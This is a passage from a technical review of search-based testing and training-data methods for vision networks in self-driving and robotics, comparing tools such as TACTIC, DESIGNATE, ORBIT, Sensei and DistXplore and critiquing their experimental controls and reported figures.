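The equal weighting favours Enlil, because its archives contain equal numbers of each category. In a random sample of 590 Waymo lens flares, about 10 would cause general failures, 80 would cause pedestrian failures and 500 would be harmless. Langford's percentages then imply:

| | Enlil's oracle | Random oracle | Always "no failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General failures recognised | 8 | 5 | 0 |
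| Pedestrian failures recognised | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| False alarms | 99 | 4 | 0 |
| All answers that are right | 75% | 85% | 85% |

The random oracle is right more often overall but is hardly more useful than a program that never warns of anything. Enlil's oracle detects many more failures but also gives a false alarm for one harmless flare in five. That may be acceptable for a slow rover but not for a car that brakes on a motorway. Langford reports no false-alarm rate for undisturbed photographs, which could matter even more because most driving is in clear conditions.

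### Balancing random contexts without a search

Developers could also correct the imbalance during training by repeating the rare contexts, or by weighting their errors more heavily in the loss function so that each category counts equally. Langford's training procedure does neither, so his random oracles are a weak baseline.

Among 1,200 random KITTI raindrops, about 200 would cause general failures, 200 would cause pedestrian failures and 800 would be harmless. Giving each failure four times the weight of a harmless drop would balance the three classes, and 200 examples might be enough to represent each kind of failure. A random set of 1,200 KITTI fog contexts would contain about 46 pedestrian failures, and if these were given more weight, the oracle would probably recognise at least some of them. Because fog has only two parameters, a developer could also test a regular 35 × 35 grid of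 settings instead of sampling at random, which would take only 1,225 contexts.

Reweighting is less promising for Waymo lens flares. A random set of 1,200 would include only about 20 general failures, so the program would have to use each one 20 times to match an archive of 400. Even if it put them on different photographs, the oracle would learn from only 20 settings of a condition with seven parameters. Enlil could be worth the extra hour here if its 400 harmful flares are not all similar.

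### Two photographs of real raindrops

Langford also applied an oracle to two Waymo photographs with real raindrops on the lens. The oracle detected the drop in both and predicted that the detector could miss objects. He presents this as a proof of concept, and it shows that an oracle trained on simulated drops can respond to real ones.

Two photographs are too few to show how often the oracle is right. An oracle with 50% accuracy would get both right one time in four. Both predictions were also warnings, so an oracle that warned about every drop would have done equally well. A proper test would need many real drops, including harmless ones, and labelled objects to show what the detector had missed. The wider evidence on real weather comes from other methods.

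### The oracle at run time

The Michigan State group later used behaviour oracles to control a rover. *MoDALAS*, by Langford, Chan and colleagues, describes a framework that compares the rover's state with a list of safety requirements. Chan, Cheng and colleagues continue this work in a journal article. The categories are simpler than in the KITTI and Waymo experiments. A context has little impact if it lowers the detector's recall by less than 5%, degrades the detector if the loss is between 5% and 10%, and compromises it if the loss is more than 10%.

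In one scenario, a lorry raises dust on a building site. The oracle predicts that the detector will be degraded, and the rover slows down and keeps further away from objects until the dust settles. In another, sunlight reflected from a windscreen causes lens flare. The oracle predicts that the detector will be compromised, and the rover stops. These scenarios show how the controller works, but they don't measure how many collisions it prevents or how often it stops the rover unnecessarily.

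*Anunnaki* (Langford, Zilberman and Cheng, 2024) presents a modular framework for this kind of run-time control. In Langford's dissertation version, the rover uses oracles to decide when to switch detectors. The oracles predicted the effect of changes in hue, saturation and lightness with 83% accuracy, and of raindrops with 87%.

Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of each category in the test. The original detector's F-score of 2% under random changes in hue, saturation and lightness implies that nearly all of those changes were harmful. On contexts like these, a program that always predicted failure might score higher than 83%.

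Langford also shows the rover in bright and dim light. In bright light, the detector found every pedestrian and the oracle predicted no problem. In dim light, the detector missed two pedestrians, the oracle predicted degraded performance, and the controller switched the rover to manual operation. The oracle's prediction was correct in both cases, but with only one example per lighting condition, this is still a demonstration.

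Like Enki, Enlil covers only simulated conditions. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a tool that instead looks for unfamiliar images. It uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input, and treats images that they reconstruct badly as unfamiliar. In a driving simulator, it predicted 77% of misbehaviours, such as collisions and leaving the road, up to six seconds in advance. This method could respond to snow without a simulation of snow, but the vision network will not necessarily fail on an unfamiliar image.

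## TACTIC and DESIGNATE, which search with learned weather and simulated scenes

Enki and Enlil need a formula for each weather effect, and it is hard to write one for snow lying on a road or for headlights at night. TACTIC (2021) instead learns weather effects from photographs. DESIGNATE (2024) varies the street scene in a driving simulator and uses a generative network to make the simulated images look like photographs. Both search for images that cause the vision network to fail, whereas Enki searches only for diversity.

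### Learning weather from photographs

An image-to-image translation network turns one kind of picture, such as a sunny road, into another, such as a rainy road. The translators discussed here are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. The generator produces images and the discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones, which forces the generator's images to become more convincing. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) explains that some translators learn from pairs of photographs of the same place in clear and bad weather, while others need only unpaired collections of clear and bad-weather photographs. Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in many small steps, are the other main source of synthetic weather.

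Unpaired photographs are much easier to collect. The testing tool DeepRoad uses them to train the UNIT network to make sunny scenes rainy or snowy, according to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). But DeepRoad always produces the same rainy version of a given photograph, so there are no settings to search.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, removed this limit with a network called MUNIT. It divides an image into a content code, which holds what clear and rainy pictures have in common, such as the shape of the road, and a style code, which holds what differs, such as the light and the amount of rain. MUNIT makes a clear photograph rainy in three steps:

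1. An encoder splits the photograph into its content code c and its clear-weather style code.
2. The program discards the clear style and draws a rainy style s, which is a list of numbers.
3. A decoder for rainy images combines the two: x′ = G(c, s).

The style s is therefore a context, and the translator is the transformation function. Applying one style to many photographs gives them all the same weather, and a different style might produce heavier rain or a darker sky.

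MUNIT is trained to rebuild images from their codes and to recover the codes from images it has generated. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) describes a further condition that pushes the style codes towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so that random draws from it should give plausible weather. Training doesn't assign a meaning to each number in a style code, so one number may affect the clouds, the light and the rain together.

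### How TACTIC searches

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced TACTIC in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (2021) to find the weather in which steering networks make the most errors. They collected YouTube driving videos for five conditions (night, sunshine, rain, snow by day and snow at night) and trained an image translator for each. They used the translators to restyle 5,614 road photographs from Udacity and tested three networks, including Chauffeur, which Tian and colleagues had tested with DeepTest.

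TACTIC uses a (1+1) evolution strategy, which has one parent and one offspring. It starts with a random style, changes it slightly, and keeps whichever of the two scores higher. It stops after 100 changes in a row without improvement, then starts again from another random style until it has four styles for each condition.

The score of a style s is

F(s) = newly covered regions / regions not yet covered + D / (1 + D)

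where D is the average change in the steering angle over all the photographs. The regions are ranges of neuron output. In the version behind the main results, each neuron has two of them, one above and one below the range of outputs it produced on the training data. Li and colleagues include this term so that the search does not repeat one type of error. But an unrealistic image can also push neurons outside their usual range.

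The balance between the two terms depends on the unit of D. If D is in degrees, a change of 10 gives 10/11, or 0.91, and a change of 30 gives 0.97, so beyond that point most comparisons depend on coverage. If D uses Udacity's scale, where 25 degrees equals 1, the same changes give 0.29 and 0.55, so larger steering errors still count for much more.

TACTIC counts an error when the network's steering angle for the synthetic image differs from its angle for the original clear photograph by more than a chosen limit. DeepTest compares the network's angle with the human driver's instead. TACTIC can therefore count an error when the network steers wrongly in clear weather and correctly in synthetic rain.

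### What the search adds to random weather

Li and colleagues compared TACTIC with two random methods. One applies four random styles. The other, random search, keeps TACTIC's score but replaces the small changes with fresh random draws, and is the kind of control that Langford's experiments lack. The table shows how many of 22,456 synthetic images changed the steering angle of one network, Dave-orig, by more than 20 degrees, averaged over ten runs:

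| Condition | Random styles | Random search | TACTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 270 | 4,783 | 13,790 |
| Sunshine | 104 | 81 | 197 |
| Rain | 45 | 188 | 3,480 |
| Snow by day | 198 | 749 | 3,397 |
| Snow at night | 2,583 | 14,917 | 17,978 |

Selecting the best of many random styles produces 80% of TACTIC's gain over unselected styles for snow at night, but only 4% for rain. Harmful styles are apparently common for snow at night and rare for rain, where small changes to a promising style work far better than new random styles.

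Unequal search effort may explain part of the difference. If random search follows the same stopping rule, it is likely to stop early. After 100 random draws, there is an even chance that none of the next 100 will beat the best so far, whereas small changes to a good style can keep improving it. TACTIC needs about 15 hours to find one style, or 300 hours for four styles in each of the five conditions, and random search might do better with that much time.

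TACTIC also caused more errors than DeepRoad in every condition at this limit, though only barely in sunshine (an average of 41.5 per 5,614 images, compared with 40). More coverage again did not mean more errors in daytime snow, where DeepRoad had slightly higher coverage but caused 90 errors, compared with 820.5 for TACTIC.

### Realistic pictures of a different road

Li and colleagues also asked 34 people, 22 of them students, to compare synthetic images with real photographs. Participants could not tell which image was real in 44% of the pairs for TACTIC and 41% for DeepRoad. They judged the real photograph more realistic in 94% of the pairs for DeepTest and 86% for PreScan, a driving simulator.

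An image can look realistic but be invalid if the translator bends the road or removes a car, because the correct steering angle may change. The survey did not test for this. The search could worsen the problem. Random styles come from the distribution that the translator learned, but repeated mutation can move a style far from it, and the score does not penalize this. Some of TACTIC's advantage in rain could therefore come from images that no longer show the original road.

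Li and colleagues left retraining to future work. The first retraining results for TACTIC come from its comparison with DESIGNATE.

### How DESIGNATE builds an image

In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) tested DeepLabV3, a network for semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a label such as "road" or "car". The network had already been trained on 2,975 labelled photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities, most of them German.

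DESIGNATE creates and tests an image in four steps:

1. The search chooses a position and direction for the camera car in AirSim, Microsoft's driving simulator.
2. AirSim produces a mask, a map that shows which pixels belong to cars, roads, buildings and so on.
3. Pix2PixHD, a GAN that learned from paired Cityscapes masks and photographs, turns the mask into a realistic street scene.
4. DeepLabV3 labels the scene, and DESIGNATE compares its answer with the mask.

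The mask guides the generation of the image and also serves as its label, so nobody has to label the image by hand. The experiments don't vary the weather, but DESIGNATE is relevant here because it offers a different source of variety and because Attaoui and colleagues compared it with TACTIC.

### Rewarding failure and variety

DESIGNATE measures failure by the intersection over union (IoU) for cars:

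IoU = correct car pixels / (correct + false + missed car pixels)

If an image has 100 car pixels and the network finds 80 of them but also marks 20 pixels of road as car, the IoU is 80 / (80 + 20 + 20), or 67%. The search looks for images that lower this figure.

DESIGNATE also aims to make each image differ from those in the archive. It uses ResNet50, a network trained on a large photograph collection, to turn each image into a list of features, then measures how far those features are from those of the nearest archived image. DESIGNATE therefore measures variety in the images themselves, whereas Enki measures it in the responses of the network under test.

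The search uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several goals. It ranks candidates by whether others beat them on both goals and breaks ties in favour of those in less crowded regions. With a population of 12 and 100 generations, it tries about 1,200 images. An image enters the archive if it differs enough from those already there. Otherwise, it replaces its nearest neighbour only if it has a lower IoU. This is similar to quality-diversity search, but without a fixed grid.

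DESIGNATE rejects images with no cars, images at least 40% filled by cars, and positions off the road. It also compares the network's IoU on the simulator's image and on the realistic version. If IoU is more than 10 points lower on the realistic version, DESIGNATE rejects it, on the assumption that Pix2PixHD has drawn the scene incorrectly.

This check can miss errors. Suppose the only car is a distant one that covers a few pixels. DeepLabV3 might miss it in the simulator's picture, and Pix2PixHD might leave it out of the realistic picture, so the IoU would be 0 for both. The difference is zero, so the image passes, and the network is counted as failing to find a car that the realistic picture doesn't contain. Attaoui and colleagues observed that distant cars tend to disappear when the GAN generates the scene.

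### Test results

Attaoui and colleagues ran each method ten times. They compared DESIGNATE with random camera positions, a version that seeks only failures, a version without the GAN, and TACTIC. They also tried DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs on either side of a failure. The table shows some of the results, where a lower IoU means harder images:

| Method | Median IoU | Mean IoU | Median feature distance |
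|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 77% | 54% | 15.0 |
| Failures only | 67% | 48% | 12.8 |
| Without the GAN | 84% | 78% | 12.9 |
| Random positions | 85% | 69% | 11.0 |
| TACTIC | 82% | 81% | 10.1 |

Seeking variety therefore makes the failures somewhat less severe. In at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images, the network labeled no car pixels correctly. Some of these images may contain no visible cars, so the true number of failures could be lower.

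The random method keeps every usable image, while DESIGNATE keeps about 720. As with Enki, a fairer control would apply DESIGNATE's selection to 1,200 random images. The mean for random positions is 69%, close to the 71% on real Cityscapes photographs, so random positions alone do not make the task much harder.

The diversity figures are less reliable than the IoU results. The listed threshold for entering the archive is a distance of 18, yet almost three quarters of the image pairs in the finished archives are closer than that. Attaoui and colleagues also measured the share of pixels that differ between two images, with medians of 73% for random positions and 97% for the failure-only search, but their statistical test shows no difference.

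### Retraining on new scenes or new weather

For retraining, Attaoui and colleagues added up to 900 images from each method to the Cityscapes training set and trained DeepLabV3 for 100 epochs, ten times per method. They then measured the IoU for cars on 500 real Cityscapes photographs:

| Training images added | Median IoU | Mean IoU | Worst 5% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 82% | 71% | 0% |
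| None, 100 extra epochs | 84% | 74% | 0% |
| TACTIC | 84% | 74% | 0% |
| Random positions | 85% | 74% | 0% |
| Failures only | 86% | 76% | 0% |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 86% | 76% | 0% |
| DESIGNATE | 90% | 82% | up to 34% |

This is better evidence for a search than Enki's retraining results, because it comes from real photographs. Retraining on random scenes gave the same mean as extra epochs alone, while retraining with DESIGNATE gave a mean 8 points higher. Searching only for failures gained only 2 points, so variety seems to matter too. The effect is still small by the usual standard, since a randomly picked result from the DESIGNATE network beats one from the network retrained on random scenes about 61% of the time. The p-values are tiny, but they exaggerate the certainty because the tests treat ten results for the same photograph as independent.

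The need for a GAN is less clear. A GAN helped DESIGNATE, but DeepJanus did slightly better without one (a median of 87% versus 86%).

Retraining on TACTIC's images gave the same median and mean as extra training on the original photographs. Attaoui and colleagues conclude that changing only the weather limits what retraining can achieve. Three features of their experiment make this conclusion hard to generalise.

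The test photographs show ordinary streets in fair weather. The result is therefore evidence that synthetic weather does not improve performance on clear pictures, but it leaves open whether synthetic weather helps in bad weather. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) uses a more suitable test. It adds synthetic bad weather to a segmentation network's training data and scores the network on real photographs of bad weather, where it did better than before.

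Many of TACTIC's images were also unusable. Attaoui and colleagues applied the five conditions to 220 Cityscapes photographs and saw no cars in the rain and daytime-snow images, for which the mean IoU was 10%. It is unclear whether these images were used in retraining. If they were, about two in five of the added images had labels for cars that weren't visible. With two of the five conditions at 10% and the others at about 80%, the overall mean should be about 52%, but it is 81% in the main results. The original TACTIC translators learned from other road scenes, which may be why they failed on Cityscapes. *AutoAWG* (2026) describes a newer translator that adds fog and rain to Cityscapes photographs without having trained on them, and reports realistic results.

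However, TACTIC had an unfair advantage. Its 220 source photographs came from the 500 in the test set, so the retrained network had already learned the correct labels for many of the test scenes. It still did no better than a network trained for extra epochs. This suggests either that TACTIC's images were poor or that training on weather changes does little to improve performance on clear photographs, but the experiment cannot show which.

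### Does the comparison apply to classifiers?

Segmentation needs a correct label for every pixel. If a translator moves the edge of a car by ten pixels, hundreds of those labels become wrong, but a classifier's single label, "automobile", is still right. Wrong labels should therefore be a smaller problem when weather translation supplies training images for a classifier. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) uses MUNIT this way and assumes that the content code holds the image's label and the style code holds the disturbance.

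The benefit of new scenes may also differ between street scenes and CIFAR-10. A street scene has many cars at different distances and angles, partly hidden by one another, and 2,975 photographs cannot contain every arrangement, so DESIGNATE supplies more. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of each class, usually with one object near the centre, and a driving simulator cannot produce more pictures of animals such as deer or frogs. The training set could still lack unusual poses or backgrounds, but these experiments do not measure the effect of adding them.

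The benefit of choosing images for both difficulty and variety seems to be the finding most likely to carry over. Attaoui and colleagues saw it again when they applied DESIGNATE to photographs of Mars, using a simulator they had built with rocks, sand, soil and bedrock. They left out TACTIC because rain and snow make little sense there. On 966 real test photographs, the median class-averaged IoU was 44% for the original network, 47% after extra epochs, 49% after retraining on random scenes, and 53% with DESIGNATE. But the 75th percentile fell from 77% for the original network to 69% with DESIGNATE, so the network became worse on the photographs it had handled best. Extra epochs alone lowered this figure to 63%. The Mars experiment also used segmentation, so the finding remains untested for a classifier.

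### When the simulator supplies no labels

DESIGNATE depends on masks, which many simulators don't provide. PANGU, for example, draws detailed planetary surfaces for space companies but does not mark which pixels are rock. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, adapted DESIGNATE to such cases. Their method, ORBIT, keeps the search for variety but replaces the IoU with one of four signs that the network may be wrong:

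- Flipping: ORBIT mirrors the image and checks whether the network's answer is mirrored too.
- Noise: ORBIT adds random noise and checks whether the answer stays the same.
- Surprise: ORBIT compares the network's neuron activity with its activity on the training images.
- Dropout: ORBIT processes the image five times with different neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

None of these proves an error. If the network overlooks a rock in both the original and the mirrored image, its answers agree perfectly but are both wrong. The flipping and noise tests also require a network that can handle mirrored or noisy images, so Attaoui and Pastore trained theirs for 20 more epochs on a half-and-half mixture before using it to guide the search.

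They tested ORBIT on Mars images. Their own simulator does provide masks, which allowed them to check the results:

| Method | Median IoU on the generated images | Median IoU on real photographs after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 44% | 50% |
| Noise | 48% | 50% |
| Surprise | 50% | 50% |
| Dropout | 63% | 49% |
| DESIGNATE | 50% | 53% |
| Random positions | 64% | 49% |

Although flipping is a simple check, it found slightly harder images than DESIGNATE did with the correct labels. Dropout was hardly better than chance, and the printed formula might explain why. The search minimises its scores, but the dropout score is low when the answers agree, so the formula taken literally would favour images on which the network is confident. The surprise score has the same problem as printed but performed well, so the program may reverse the sign.

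The gains from retraining are small. Three of the four versions beat random positions by one point at the median. Their advantage was larger on the hardest photographs, where the 5th percentile was between 19% and 21%, compared with 11% for random positions. However, training for extra epochs without any new images gave 17%.

In these experiments, Pix2PixHD still used the masks to generate the images. Attaoui and Pastore therefore repeated the experiments with CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images and translates the simulator's picture directly. The medians after retraining were 50% or 51%, so removing the masks at this stage did not make the results worse. But people would still have to label the selected images before retraining, which for segmentation means outlining every rock and patch of sand in 650 to 870 images. Random images would need the same labelling, so a developer would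 have to decide whether a gain of one or two percentage points over random positions justifies the search.

### What each method requires

| | Enki | TACTIC | DESIGNATE | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of images | A formula for each condition | Clear and bad-weather photographs, not paired | A simulator with masks, and labelled photographs | A simulator without masks, and photographs |
| What the search varies | Settings such as drop size | A style vector | Camera position and direction | Camera position and direction |
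| Source of the correct answer | The original label | The network's answer in clear weather | The simulator's mask | People, after the search |

A formula needs the fewest resources for simple effects and is the easiest to understand. If Enki selects a drop with a radius of 9 pixels, a developer knows what to test next. TACTIC can produce effects that nobody knows how to write as a formula, but its style vector does not show what made the network fail, so the developer has to guess from the pictures. TACTIC also needs photographs of each condition. A developer with hundreds of labelled snow photographs could test on them directly, so TACTIC is most useful when the available snow photographs have no labels.

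A simulator can move the camera and rearrange the view, which neither a formula nor a weather translator can do. But *SeFaR* (2026) points out that methods combining simulators with generative models can explore only what the simulator's parameters allow. DESIGNATE also cannot vary the weather, because its generator, Pix2PixHD, receives only the mask, which records where the cars are but not whether it is raining or dark. Even if AirSim simulated a storm, Pix2PixHD would draw the scene in the weather of its Cityscapes training photographs. To search over scenes and weather together, a developer would have to apply a raindrop formula or a weather translator to the finished image.

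## Sensei and DistXplore, which choose hard or varied images for training

In the experiments with DESIGNATE, retraining helped more when the search rewarded variety as well as failure. Sensei and DistXplore each emphasise one of these goals. Sensei trains a network on hard images, which are versions of a photograph that give the network a high loss. DistXplore adds images that differ from the training data in many ways. Both tools make simpler changes than adding rain or fog, such as rotating, shifting or brightening the photograph.

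### One epoch of Sensei

Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020) based Sensei on fuzzing, a way of testing software with randomly altered inputs, in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. In Sensei, a context is a combination of up to six changes to an image: rotation by up to 30 degrees, a shift of up to 10% of the image's size, slight shearing, zoom of up to 10%, brightness changes of up to 32 levels out of 255, and contrast changes of up to 20%. A person should still recognise the object after these changes, but rotating or shifting a photograph leaves black areas at its edges, which a real camera would not produce.

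Sensei looks for network weights θ that minimise the average over all training photographs of

max L(θ, T(g, x), y)

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the maximum is over all permitted contexts g. The network should therefore do well even on the hardest version of each photograph. Finding that version exactly would take too long, so Sensei approximates it with a genetic algorithm.

In the first epoch, the network trains on the original photographs. Sensei also draws a population of random contexts for each one. Every later epoch has five steps:

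1. For each photograph, Sensei breeds ten new contexts (in the main experiments). It makes some by crossover between two parents and the others by changing one setting of a single parent.
2. It replaces any context outside the permitted ranges and applies the ten to the original photograph. Starting from the original each time prevents distortions from building up.
3. It runs the network on the ten altered images and computes the loss for each, using the original label.
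4. It puts the image with the highest loss into the training set in place of the photograph, and keeps the best contexts as parents for the next epoch.
5. The optimiser trains the network on the new set, which is the same size as the original one.

The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose p is 0.9 for a stop sign rotated by 5 degrees, and 0.2 for the same sign rotated by 25 degrees and shifted left. The losses are 0.11 and 1.61, so Sensei trains on the second version.

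The network learns from these images, so a context that is hard in one epoch may be easy in the next, and the search then has to find another hard one. Each photograph also has its own context. The training images are therefore varied as well as hard, although Sensei does not reward variety.

A faster version, Sensei-SA, skips photographs on which the network is already robust. It stops breeding contexts for a photograph when the loss is at most 0.001 on every version it has checked, which means that p is at least 99.9%. It then checks that photograph with one image per epoch and resumes breeding if the loss rises above 0.001.

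### What breeding adds to random changes

Gao and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets: German traffic signs, clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and faces (IMDB). They compared Sensei with ordinary training and with two random methods, random augmentation and Worst-of-10. Random augmentation gives each photograph one random context per epoch. Worst-of-10, which Engstrom and colleagues had proposed, draws ten random contexts and trains on the one with the highest loss.

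Their measure, robust accuracy, is the share of test photographs that the network labels correctly in every context tested. This is a strict standard. If a network labelled each version correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would label all of 100 versions correctly only 13% of the time. The table shows average robust accuracy, in per cent, for combinations of rotation, shift and shear, except in the last row:

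| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random | Worst-of-10 | Sensei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2.0 | 73.3 | 84.0 | 88.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 57.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| Faces | 28.7 | 71.6 | 76.9 | 81.8 |
| House numbers | 0.6 | 65.6 | 75.7 | 80.2 |
| All 15 networks | 4.8 | 65.8 | 75.3 | 79.9 |
| All six changes, 13 networks | 0.5 | 43.8 | 59.4 | 66.0 |

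Worst-of-10 is close to the control that Langford's experiments lack. It selects from random contexts without breeding them, and it evaluates as many images per epoch as Sensei. Sensei did better than worst-of-10 on all 15 networks, so the evolutionary search helps. But with three kinds of change, random augmentation produces 81% of Sensei's gain over ordinary training, selecting the worst of ten adds 13%, and breeding adds 6%. With all six kinds, the shares are 66%, 24% and 10%, which fits the idea that evolution is more useful when there are more settings to search.

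The test images had the same kinds of artificial change as the training images, so these results do not show how well the networks handle real photographs taken at odd angles or in poor light. Robust accuracy also depends on the worst version of each photograph, which favours methods that train on the worst versions.

Compared with ordinary training, Sensei's training on hard images raised accuracy on unaltered images for four of the five datasets, for example from 88.0% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 92.8% to 89.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Gao and colleagues do not report accuracy on unaltered images for the two random methods, so simple augmentation might have produced the same improvements.

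Sensei's main drawback is its training time. On three networks, it took about six times as long as ordinary training. Worst-of-10 usually takes about as long as Sensei, because both evaluate ten extra images per photograph. Sensei-SA reduced training time by about a quarter on average compared with worst-of-10, and its robust accuracy was still 2 to 4 points higher. It saved no time on the age-estimation task, where few of the face photographs qualified for skipping.

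The skipping rule has to be strict. When Gao and colleagues skipped a photograph as soon as the network labelled all the checked versions correctly, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.4% to 49.4%. The network evidently still had much to learn from images it labelled correctly but with little confidence.

### The hardest image is not always the best one

Gao and colleagues also tried searching after training instead of during it. For each photograph, they generated as many variants as Sensei would over a whole training run (1,000 for 100 epochs). They then added each photograph's highest-loss variant to the training data and trained for five more epochs.

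This method scored 10 to 27 points below Sensei in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it reached 43.7%, compared with 57.4% for random augmentation. The network may therefore learn less from a single very hard image per photograph than from a changing series of easier ones. But five epochs may also have been too few, since the network had not trained on altered images before.

Another experiment used neuron coverage instead of loss as Sensei's fitness measure. Robust accuracy stayed within one point on four datasets and fell by three points on traffic signs, while training took 50% longer. Perhaps the steady supply of new contexts matters more than how hard each one is, although images that raise coverage may also tend to be hard.

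### How DistXplore measures a set of images

*DistXplore* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) evolves whole sets of images. It starts with 100 training photographs from one class, such as cats, and a different target class, such as dogs. Each candidate is a version of the whole set, and each photograph in it can be changed differently. Crossover swaps images between two sets, and mutation further alters a few images. The search uses a population of 100 sets and runs for up to 30 generations.

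DistXplore compares the network's outputs for a candidate set with its outputs for 100 photographs of the target class. It uses the raw outputs, before the network turns them into probabilities. The distance between the two groups is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(X, Y) = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here k measures how similar two outputs are. It is 1 for identical outputs and approaches 0 as they become more different. The first two terms compare outputs within each group, including each output with itself, and the third compares outputs across the groups. If the groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel to 0.

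For a small example, let each output be a single number and let k(a, b) = e^−(a − b)². If the target class has outputs of 0 and 1, four candidate sets would have these distances:

| Outputs of the candidate set | MMD |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 |

The third set has the same average as the target class but less spread, so its distance from the class is still above 0. A measure based only on averages would give a distance of 0.

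To test a network, DistXplore pushes the distance towards 0. The network's outputs for the altered cats then resemble its outputs for real dogs, which makes its errors hard to detect. One detector caught 24% to 68% of these errors, depending on the network and dataset, but 81% to 100% of the errors from PGD, a standard adversarial attack.

### Choosing varied sets for retraining

For retraining, Wang, Xie and colleagues want sets at many different distances from many classes. They divide the range of distances to each target class into intervals and define diversity as

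diversity = intervals covered / (number of other classes × intervals per class)

With ten classes and ten intervals, the cat sets can cover 90 intervals. Sets that cover 45 of them have a diversity of 50%.

DistXplore fills the intervals by keeping sets from different stages of the search described above, rather than running a separate search for each interval. Early sets still resemble cats to the network, while later ones increasingly resemble dogs. Ten intervals for each of the 90 pairs of classes give 900 sets, or 90,000 images. These all come from 1,000 original photographs, so their variety comes from the alterations rather than the scenes.

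Wang, Xie and colleagues trained ten networks for 20 more epochs with these images, and did the same with equal numbers of images from 14 other methods. They tested the networks on images that the various tools had generated from new photographs and that the original networks had mislabelled. Average accuracy across the ten networks was 79% after retraining with DistXplore and 73% with the next best method, LSA, which selects images that cause unusual neuron activity.

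A breakdown by source is more informative because DistXplore itself produced a quarter of the test images. The table gives VGG16's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. DeepHunter searches for neuron coverage, and the last column contains errors from LSA and another tool that takes the training distribution into account.

| Retraining images | DistXplore's errors | Adversarial attacks | DeepHunter's errors | LSA and similar |
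|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistXplore | 59 | 75 | 38 | 83 |
| LSA | 47 | 55 | 28 | 80 |
| DeepHunter | 36 | 66 | 37 | 73 |
| PGD | 7 | 95 | 9 | 53 |

Each method tends to do well on errors like its own, but DistXplore also beats LSA and DeepHunter on errors that came from neither method being compared. This is good evidence that the network learns something more general from DistXplore's images. PGD, by contrast, scores 95% on adversarial attacks but less than 10% on errors that involve rotation or shifting.

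The overall scores may be unreliable. For this network, the article reports an overall accuracy of 83% with DistXplore, but the four groups average 64%. For all nine methods in the breakdown, the reported overall score equals the last group's score. DistXplore would still rank first by the average.

The article compares its method with 14 rivals but not with simple random augmentation, which accounted for most of Sensei's gain. It also doesn't report accuracy on unaltered photographs after retraining.

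Another experiment varied the diversity of the retraining images but kept their number the same. Using only one target class for each starting class reduced average accuracy from 79% to 65%. Using all the target classes but only one interval for each reduced it to 74%. Variety therefore improved accuracy, and variety across classes helped most.

### Three ways to organise the search

| | Enki | Sensei | DistXplore |
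|---|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One context, applied to many photographs | A separate context for each photograph | A set of 100 altered photographs |
| When the search runs | Before retraining from fresh weights | During training, one generation per epoch | Before 20 epochs of further training |
| What the search rewards | A response unlike those in the archive | High loss | Outputs that resemble another class |

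DistXplore's variety comes from the choice of sets after the search, whereas Enki rewards variety during it.

Enki tends to miss small raindrops that matter in only a few photographs. Sensei searches each photograph separately, so it could find these drops if a developer gave it a function that adds raindrops.

But invalid images would also be a more serious problem for Sensei than they are for Enki. If Sensei used Enki's wide ranges, the hardest version of a photograph could be totally dark, and Sensei might train on it epoch after epoch.

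Enki's search takes much less computation than Sensei's. If Enki tests each of its 500 contexts on 1,000 photographs, the network processes 500,000 images, as many as Sensei needs to choose its training images for a single epoch on CIFAR-10. But Enki's archive reflects the network before retraining, while Sensei keeps adjusting its choices as the network learns.

### Comparing hardness and variety directly

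*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) offers a more direct comparison. It trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and tested the network on 15 kinds of simulated corruption, including noise, blur and weather. All the training methods below except PGD combine several simple image operations. AugMix chooses the operations, their strengths and the proportions of the mixture at random. AdvMax adjusts the strengths and proportions to raise the loss. AugMax chooses the operations and strengths at random, then adjusts only the proportions to make the resulting image harder for the network.

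| Training method | Emphasis | Accuracy on clear images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 78.0% | 48.5% |
| AugMix | Variety | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| PGD | Hardness | 60.9% | 47.7% |
| AdvMax | Hardness | 56.6% | 38.7% |
| AugMax | Both | 78.5% | 64.0% |

Training on images that were only varied worked far better than training on images that were only hard, and AdvMax did worse than no special training. Making varied images somewhat harder helped slightly. Part of AugMax's gain comes from extra layers in the network, but when both methods used those layers on another network, AugMax still beat AugMix by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100.

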